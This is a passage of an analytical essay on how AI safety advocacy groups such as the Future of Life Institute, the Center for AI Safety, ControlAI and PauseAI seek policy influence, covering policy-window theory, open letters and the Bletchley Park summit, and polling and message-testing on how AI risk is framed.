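The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some subjects get onto the government's agenda and others don't. The evidence in his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, included 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe three "streams" in the theory: problems that need attention, policy proposals and political conditions. Occasionally these line up in a policy window, which often closes quickly.

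People who try to use these windows are called policy entrepreneurs. Cairney (2017) says in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that they frame a problem, have a solution ready and act when policymakers have both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. A small group can do much of this on a small budget. For example, it can write a bill in a quiet year and offer it to lawmakers after an accident. But the group has to still exist when the accident happens, and the Center for AI Policy closed before it got that chance.

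The theory is easy to apply after the event, because any new law can seem to have passed through a window. Cairney complains that most scholars use Kingdon's ideas superficially. For a fair test, someone would have to say in advance what would open a window, then count the windows that produced nothing. Getting onto the agenda is also only part of the task. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, treats why governments never adopt some policies on their agendas as a separate problem.

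### Committed minorities in the laboratory

Activists sometimes cite experiments in which a small, determined minority changes a group's behaviour. *Influence of a Consistent Minority* (Moscovici and colleagues, 1969) reports an early one, in which groups of four real participants and two actors named the colour of 36 blue slides. When the actors called every slide green, the real participants said "green" 8.42% of the time, or about three slides each. When the actors called only 24 of the slides green, the figure was 1.25%.

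Consistency clearly mattered, but the effect was small. The actors made up a third of each group, yet more than nine-tenths of the answers did not change. The influence may have extended beyond the spoken answers, though, since Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) write that the consistent minority had also affected people's private responses.

A later experiment produced complete reversals. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added committed players who always used a different name.

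In the five groups where less than 25% of players were committed, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five where 25% to 31% were committed, most of the others switched to it. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed player made the difference between failure and success.

The researchers' model helps explain why the change is so sudden. Players remember roughly their last 12 partners and choose the name most likely to match the next one. Suppose that only committed players use the new name so far, and that an ordinary player switches after meeting it in at least seven of the last 12 rounds. If committed players make up 10% of the group, the chance that an ordinary player has reached that threshold at any given moment is about 0.005%. At 25%, it is about 1.4%, nearly 300 times as high. Each person who switches then makes others more likely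 to meet the new name, so more of them may switch too.

Centola and colleagues acknowledge that the 25% threshold is not universal. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) cites estimates ranging from almost zero to about 40%. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that thresholds depend on how people are connected and how much they remember.

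Even if the figure were right, it would be very hard for a political movement to reach. A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people. The million or so people who have signed the Future of Life Institute's declaration would be less than half of 1% of American adults, even if all of them were American.

A legislature also works differently from the naming game. The players didn't care which name won and were paid to agree, whereas a safety law creates winners and losers. Nobody in the game organised a countercampaign. All the players had equal power, but a committee chair can stop a bill that many colleagues support. In the US Senate, 25 committed senators can't pass a law, but 41 can block most bills. The experiments may be a better guide to informal norms, such as whether AI researchers feel comfortable talking about extinction, because researchers have reasons to match their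 colleagues.

### Four levels of influence

Claims that a group is influential can refer to very different achievements. It helps to separate four levels.

| Level | What counts | Typical evidence | Why it may mean little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The public, press or officials notice the issue | Polls, news coverage, speeches | People may lose interest or prefer another solution |
| Access | Decision-makers meet the group or use its material | Meeting records, testimony, edits to drafts | Officials may listen and do nothing |
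| Public commitments | A politician or company promises to act | Pledges, signed statements, party programmes | The promise may be vague or easy to break |
| Binding change | A law, regulation, court order or contract imposes a duty | Legal texts, enforcement records | The rule may be weak or poorly enforced |

A group doesn't have to pass through these levels in order. An amendment can become law with almost no public attention, and a famous open letter may lead to no access. Stopping a harmful law also belongs at the highest level, although it produces no new legal text as evidence.

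Whether a group's influence is disproportionate also depends on the group's size. A ten-person group that adds one useful clause to a law may have achieved more per employee than a large trade association that rewrites half of it, even though the association had more influence overall.

### What would have happened anyway

The attribution problem is that knowing a group's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing without a group's help and a 40% chance with it. If the bill passes, the group will probably claim a victory, even though the bill would have passed anyway in three out of four such cases.

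A group can get everything it asked for and still have had no effect, especially if it asked for something popular, so counting its wins can overstate its influence. Hall and Deardorff point out that studies of votes will underestimate the effect of lobbying if it mainly makes allies work harder. An ally who would have voted yes anyway may have spent months winning over colleagues because a lobbyist helped.

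Coalitions make it harder to assign credit. If a bill needs the help of three groups to pass, each can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without its help. If help from any one of the three would have been enough, none can truthfully say this, even though the bill would have failed if none had helped. Adding up the groups' claims could give them credit for the same law three times or not at all.

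Some evidence is better than a group's own account of its influence. If a sentence first appears in a group's draft and later in the law, the group probably helped write the law, though the law might have passed without that sentence. Opponents who admit that a group beat them are more believable than its allies, but they may exaggerate the group's power in order to raise money or excuse a defeat. Comparisons can help too. Haas and the other contributors compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and compared countries with active expert networks to countries without them. For AI laws, researchers could compare similar American states with and without a campaign, although advocates tend to choose states where they already expect to win.

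### Conditions to test

The theories suggest several conditions under which a small AI safety group should have more influence than expected for its size. Researchers testing these theories should record whether each condition holds before learning a campaign's result, and should include campaigns that failed.

- The issue is unoccupied, meaning that few lobbyists worked on it before the group arrived. The group's success rate should fall as industry hires more of them.
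- Experts agree. Advocates should win more often on claims that most researchers accept than on claims that divide them.
- A proposal is ready. Lawmakers who act after an incident should borrow more from drafts that already exist than from ones that groups write afterwards.
- A powerful legislator already supports the goal. The same help from a group should achieve more in a committee chair's office than in an ordinary member's.
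- A shock has disrupted normal politics. New rules should be more common in the months after a serious incident than in similar periods without one.
- The opponent is divided. Bills that split the AI companies should pass more often than bills that they all oppose.
- A latent public majority exists: neutrally worded polls show that most people support the proposal, but few consider it a priority. Publicity should help in this case, and it should do little or even backfire where most people are opposed.

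## Expert statements and open letters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has about 35 full-time staff, according to its press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Officials have little reason to defer to a group of that size, but they may listen to a Nobel Prize winner or the head of an AI company. An open letter signed by such people lets the group draw on their authority.

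### How the borrowing works

The extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 is the clearest example of the method. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that he initiated the statement.

The organisers' 22-word statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy, so experts who disagreed about remedies could all sign. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

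The centre then recruited signatories in private. According to Roose, it first showed the text to a few famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak more freely. The text then spread through the leading AI companies, where some employees signed. Early famous names probably made it safer for others to join, since Krueger says researchers used to fear that talking about extinction would hurt their careers. The centre's *Statement on AI Risk* page says it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Researchers who are privately worried may stay silent because nobody else seems to be, and a public list corrects that impression for everyone at once.

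The public saw the list of signatories only once it was impressive enough to be news. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) saved journalists some work by noting that the signatories included the two most cited computer scientists and the people who wrote the standard AI textbooks. FLI seems to have coordinated its October 2025 statement even more tightly. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared at 12:01 a.m. Washington time, which suggests that reporters had the text in advance.

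In the last step, an official repeats the message. When British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech that October, he attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts" and did not mention the Center for AI Safety.

### Three statements and what followed

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | FLI | Center for AI Safety | FLI |
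| Launch | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make extinction risk a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Early signatories | Over 1,100 | Over 350 | Over 700 |

The pause letter had the most detailed demands. The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest model. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause, which governments would impose if the companies did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Fortune (2023) reported that the early signatories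 included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

No laboratory paused, but few signatories seem to have expected one to. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, most of whom had probably heard from FLI before the letter was public. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and the letter did much better at getting it. The study was a student project with a small sample, and the three-quarters who didn't respond may have had different views.

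The number of signatures is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 31,810 on its page, whereas Struckman and Kupiec report that the total passed 50,000 within two months. FLI says it removes spam and duplicates and has staff review the names, which might explain the gap.

The extinction statement had fewer signatories than the pause letter, but they had closer ties to the AI companies. Roose notes that few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, though Meta's leaders did not. The statement asked for nothing specific, so nobody can say exactly what would count as success. Krueger told the Canadian MPs that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk.

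For the superintelligence statement, FLI recruited signatories from well beyond science, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; evangelical leaders; and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The 2023 statements had shown that experts were worried, and this one also showed that the worry was bipartisan.

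The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Statement on Superintelligence* had more than 700 signatories at launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). FLI said the total passed 15,000 on the first day. Its website later listed 134,015, but the statement's own page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, so the two figures may date from different times. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has not adopted the prohibition the statement calls for.

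### Did the letters change coverage or opinion?

The press covered the letters, but it is much harder to show that the letters changed how it covers AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp rise in news about AI. Research of this kind mostly maps the themes and tone of articles, and no study seems to have isolated the effect of the letters. This is difficult to do because the pause letter came out just after GPT-4, and the extinction statement came out in the same month that Hinton left Google.

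Evidence on public opinion has a similar gap. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a survey by Rethink, an effective altruist group, in which 59% of 2,407 American respondents supported the 2023 letters. The paper uses one name for both the pause letter and the extinction statement, so the figure doesn't show how many people wanted a pause. One survey also can't show whether the letters changed anyone's mind. A better test would be to show a random half of respondents a letter and its signatories, then compare their answers with the other half's.

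### From the statements to Bletchley Park

British policy changed quickly in 2023. In March the government proposed a light-touch, "pro-innovation" approach to AI. Hayward (2023) recalled this proposal in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, published the day after the extinction statement. By early November the government was hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and setting up an institute to test advanced models.

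The first documented link is a meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the evening of Wednesday 24 May, reported in Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023), an article on a University of Sheffield student site. A *TIME* article carried by Magzter, a digital newsstand, appears to describe the same meeting. Two people with knowledge of it said that Sunak asked the chief executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to the summit.

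The meeting took place six days before the extinction statement was public. The executives may have already signed it, since the text had been circulating in their companies, or the two sources may have confused the order of events. If the account is right, Sunak learned of the statement before the newspapers did. But according to the article, Britain was planning the summit at the time of the meeting. If so, the publicity on 30 May can't have given Sunak the idea, although private knowledge of the statement might have.

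Sunak announced the summit in June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic" and mentions the statement and the rise of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, chaired the government's new AI taskforce.

The best evidence of influence is *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 26 October. Sunak quoted the extinction statement and argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of these risks. He then announced the world's first AI Safety Institute. The US government announced its own the following week.

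At Bletchley, governments agreed to hold more summits and commissioned a scientific report on AI led by Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 statements. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged this outcome near the upper end of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. Bengio's report became the International AI Safety Report, a lasting result of the summit.

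These documents show that Sunak knew about the statement and used it to justify his policy, but not that he would have acted differently without it. ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026), so Hassabis's signature may have added little to what he could tell Sunak in person. Sunak had political motives too. The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* quotes a *Times* editor who thought that only one of his three aims for the summit had much to do with AI.

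The government adopted only part of the campaigners' view. Its discussion paper could not rule out an existential threat but called one "highly unlikely", as City A.M.'s *No10* reported. Sunak told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The government publicly committed money and staff to the new institute but set no binding rules for developers. The institute could study advanced models, but it relied on companies' cooperation to get access to them.

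The statement probably strengthened Sunak's case for the summit and helped put extreme risks near the top of the agenda. Whether it caused the summit is unknown. Government records showing when officials first proposed the summit and what reasons they gave could help answer this.

### Objections to the letters

Some critics doubted the sincerity of company heads who warned about AI while continuing to build it. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) centered on this contrast. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, pointed out that some signatories could pause development themselves. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine*. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, within four months of signing the pause letter.

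The usual reply is that a company that stops alone loses to its rivals. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, blamed intense competition and the companies' lack of trust that others would pause too. This explains why no company stopped alone, but not why none publicly promised to stop if its rivals did the same. Although the executives had the clearest conflict of interest among the signatories, their signatures were unusually valuable to the campaign. Sunak gave the developers' own warnings as a reason to act, and the executives may have impressed him more than the other signatories did.

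Other critics think the letters exaggerate what AI can do and distract from harm it already causes. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and others said the pause letter promoted a science-fiction scenario. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, argued in 2025 that warnings about humanity's survival can seem neutral because few people disagree with them, but still draw attention away from immediate problems. At a Royal Society event the day before Sunak's speech, an expert panel made a similar complaint about the government's focus, Computer Weekly reported.

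The organisers can point out that the pause letter also warned about propaganda and job losses, and that the Center for AI Safety's press release called it crucial to address present harms. In October 2023 FLI and Encode published a joint letter on present and future dangers. But these replies are weaker for the extinction statement, because its 22 words mention no present harm from AI and Sunak quoted the statement, not the press release. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that the summit focused on the most advanced models and drew attention to long-term risks.

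A long list of names can also hide disagreement. FLI's press release for the superintelligence statement announced a call for a "prohibition", yet it quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Benjamin Rosman, another of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees, said that people weigh up such a document and sign if they agree with it on average. That is a reasonable way to decide, but it means officials should not treat a signature as support for the organiser's whole programme.

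### How a small community produced its own experts

Open letters draw on expertise built up beforehand. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how people who shared an interest in effective altruism and existential risk became a recognised source of knowledge about AI. It describes a typical path in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and gets career advice from the same community. The student then takes a job at an AI company and follows research on the community's web forums.

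Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities: online community-building, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another and that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have merged. A fund financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried sped up the process in 2022 by paying for research, media and new organisations, until his company went bankrupt. As members moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, they took the community's ideas with them. An official who consults several of these people may therefore get advice that is less independent than it seems.

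This criticism applies better to the groups that organised the letters than to the most famous signatories. Hinton and Bengio made their names through research on neural networks, independently of the AI safety community. Their support is some evidence that the concern had spread beyond the people who first promoted it. Officials cannot judge from the statement how likely extinction is, because it contains no estimate or new research.

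*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) disputes how Ahmed and colleagues define the field. It quotes their description of safety practitioners as mainly interested in preventing long-term catastrophes, and argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. Under a broader definition, the community they studied is only one part of AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* questions the field's distance from universities, suggesting that researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

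Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the usual standards of AI research are too weak for claims about safety and proposes stricter ones, including independent checks. In a pilot study of ten papers on making AI systems safe, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. One person classified all the papers, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28%.

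## The contest over how AI risk is described

The open letters of 2023 and 2025 described AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Other campaigners describe it as a danger to children or jobs, while enthusiasts describe it as a source of wealth that regulation would hold back. Political scientists call this framing, which means presenting an issue so that certain causes, victims and remedies come to mind first. A lawmaker who accepts one of these descriptions is often closer to accepting the remedy it suggests.

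| Description | Who promotes it | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | ControlAI, PauseAI, Future of Life Institute | A pause, or a ban on superintelligence |
| Harm to children | Encode, child-protection groups, MAGA Populists | Age limits and safer design for chatbots |
| Lost jobs | Unions, populists of left and right | Protection for displaced workers |
| Concentrated corporate power | AI Populists | Public stakes in AI companies, moratoriums on data centres |
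| Discrimination and surveillance | AI ethics groups | Audits of automated decisions, limits on tracking |
| The race with China | Tech Right, Trump administration | Few restrictions on American developers |
| Abundance held back by regulation | Tech Right | One light federal law that overrides state laws |

The same description of a problem can support different policies. The race with China can be used to argue against regulating American developers, but also for the export controls on advanced chips that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants. People who rarely agree on the causes of a problem can also support the same remedy, as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders did in June 2026 when they proposed that the public should own stakes in AI companies.

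Candidates in the 2026 midterm elections mostly described AI risk in terms of voters' daily lives. In *The year tech started losing*, Weigel (2026) describes Democrats and Republicans campaigning against data centres, AI-powered licence-plate cameras and phones in schools, and finds no techno-optimism in any of the campaigns.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

AI ethics researchers have long complained that talk of catastrophic AI risk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. They argue that a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation can read only so many proposals. People whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job rarely have lobbyists, so they depend more than most on officials noticing them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' view that influential plans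 for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

These critics add that warnings about future systems benefit AI companies by making their products sound powerful and by steering lawmakers towards rules for systems that do not exist yet and away from liability for those already on sale. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to poorer countries, arguing that wealthy parties in the global North who put humanity's survival first can remain "ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere. It cites misinformation in Kenya that predates today's chatbots.

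The critics also doubt the evidence. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to warrant concern. A harm a thousand times as bad as another deserves as much attention if it is a thousandth as likely.

That principle doesn't establish what the probability is. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) breaks the usual case for extinction into three steps, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and then has goals that are lethal to humans. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the probability of all three at 12.5%. Doubts about every step therefore lower the estimated risk a great deal without making it negligible. But opponents can dispute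 any of the three steps, whereas a campaigner who describes a child harmed by a chatbot can point to a court file.

Even if the critics are wrong about the probability of extinction, they could be right that discussing it draws attention away from other concerns. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on individuals through three online experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

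One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings.

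| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

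The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Only one figure in the bottom three rows is negative, though all three should be if reading about extinction pushed out other worries. That drop, of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in every group also continued to think AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that reading about extinction stops people caring about bias or misinformation.

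The experiments are much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another, but a committee chair may not have that freedom. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year and gives two of them to extinction. Other harms lose two hearings if the total stays at ten, but none if the publicity persuades the chair to hold twelve. Hoes and Gilardi's data can't show which happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar point, that their result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

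Evidence is mixed on whether talk of extinction takes lawmakers' time away from more immediate issues. The Bletchley Park summit concentrated on the most advanced models, and Britain's House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears of existential risk must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But in its 2025 session, California's legislature passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and SB 243, on companion chatbots. Nobody knows how these policymakers would have acted if fewer people had talked about extinction.

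The critics' claim about money depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving might otherwise have spent its AI safety money on malaria or chicken welfare rather than on research on algorithmic bias.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Independent polls from the autumn of 2026 show wide support for regulating AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of American adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% opposed it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults surveyed in September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, said AI was developing too quickly, while 8% said too slowly. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) also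 finds that worry about the speed of development is growing, and that young adults are driving a rise in environmental and educational concerns.

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. According to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. The parties agree more about goals. Similar shares of each told AP-NORC that the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, though they disagreed about environmental harm and competition with other countries. Thirty-nine percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

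Respondents give up nothing by agreeing in this way. Politicians care more about salience, the weight voters give an issue when it competes with others. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in October.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents to its October survey wanted more regulation of AI, but only 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. Navigator is a progressive-aligned pollster, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

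The 21% was still up sharply from 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026 and 16% in September. No other issue in the survey gained as much that year, and AI was by then about as high a priority as crime or taxes. Safety groups were campaigning hard in those months, but Americans were also hearing about rogue AI agents and fighting over data centres, and the poll can't separate their effects.

People feel more strongly about AI when it might affect them directly. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans would oppose a data centre near them, including 48% who would oppose it strongly. Fear for one's own job is less common than the news might suggest. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a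 year.

The wording of a question can change how frightened the public appears. When Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 73% were very or somewhat concerned. In the same survey, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. People can fear both, but a campaigner who quotes only the 73% gives the false impression that loss of control is the public's main worry about AI.

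Both sides could also use the results of Quinnipiac's question about the pace of AI development. Given four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. PauseAI could truthfully report that 77% want AI companies to slow down or stop, and an industry lobbyist that 70% did not choose the option to stop.

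People name AI as a likely cause of human extinction much less often when the pollster does not mention AI first. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. An estimated 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. The survey is two years old, and the share naming AI may well be higher now.

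### Which messages move people

Message tests are meant to show which arguments would change people's minds or get them to act, whereas polls measure what people already think. People with a stake in the results have run most of the message tests about AI.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers work for the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

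Jobs scored highest of the six themes in the message test. Children came close behind and scored more consistently, with all three messages about them performing well. Existential risk scored lowest overall, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain, so a theme can test well and still produce few calls to Congress.

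This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important by forcing them to choose. But it gives only relative scores, so a message that persuaded everyone could still finish last if the other 17 were slightly better. With three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can also greatly lower a theme's score. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist.

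Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons for the weak result on extinction. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. All three are plausible, but the message test checked none of them. It could not distinguish people who found extinction too frightening to think about from people who did not believe in it.

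In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. In a funding application for what appears to be the same project, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the organisation said it wanted to give AI safety campaigners evidence they could use immediately. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Because the top theme scored exactly 100, the scores are probably relative rather than percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

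Extinction motivated people least in both the British and American tests. What motivated people most varied between the tests, which may be due to the different countries, methods or lists of themes. A British campaign that led with jobs because of the American result would be using a message that scored only 58 in Britain.

Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction can change what people believe, but the message tests suggest that such warnings are bad at getting people to act.

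### Whether to lead with extinction

These results have intensified an old dispute inside the movement. In 2026, a technology entrepreneur who had recently taken up AI safety argued that campaigners should stop opening with the risk of extinction when they address the public. The entrepreneur still considered the risk important, but PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, had attracted about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania had collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is not quite fair, since signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march.

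The entrepreneur's plan was to start with harms people can see and broaden the resulting rules over time. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had viewed harmful material on Instagram, a British campaign helped produce the Online Safety Act, a broad law that ministers have since extended to AI chatbots. Similarly, a law passed to protect children from AI companions might set up testing and incident reporting that regulators could later apply to the most powerful systems. The entrepreneur called this step unproven. One reader who thought fears of extinction were overblown replied that they would never join a movement devoted only to that risk, but would join one about visible harms.

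ControlAI's British campaign statement mentions "the risk of extinction from AI" in its first sentence. García Martínez, who gave the briefings for ControlAI, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when staff showed a draft to MPs and parliamentary aides, all of them predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement. García Martínez admits to sometimes believing the critics, and concludes that campaigners should need a lot of evidence before dropping an important message.

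García Martínez also thinks that changing the message for each audience destroys trust, because politicians compare notes. This is a problem for anyone who uses one worry to recruit supporters for a policy about another. A parent who joined a campaign about chatbots may feel deceived if they learn that its leaders mainly want to ban superintelligence.

Still, the 100 signatures do not prove that naming extinction works better. The statement also attributes the warning to Nobel Prize winners and company heads, praises the benefits of specialised AI, and asks the government to keep its existing promise to regulate the most powerful systems. Parliamentarians could have signed for any of these reasons. García Martínez also says that sexualised deepfakes had led some of them to ask whether existing law was adequate, so concern about a more immediate harm may have made them more receptive. For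 a fair test, researchers could show a random half of lawmakers the same statement without the word "extinction" and compare support between the two groups.

Others in the movement worry more about who would join than about which danger comes first. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who expects that a popular movement would adopt crude slogans and push for unworkable policies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, cited arguments about data centres' water use as an example of the two sides failing to agree on basic facts. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab answered that technical experts underestimate the public. As a compromise, PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they support its proposed solutions.

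The evidence fits using different messages in different settings better than it fits either side's position. ControlAI had about an hour with each politician, or at least long enough to answer objections, whereas the message tests gave people a sentence or a short text. Extinction may be a reasonable subject for a private briefing but a poor one for a leaflet. Politicians also read leaflets, so a group can't fully separate the two.

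### Industry's counter-campaign

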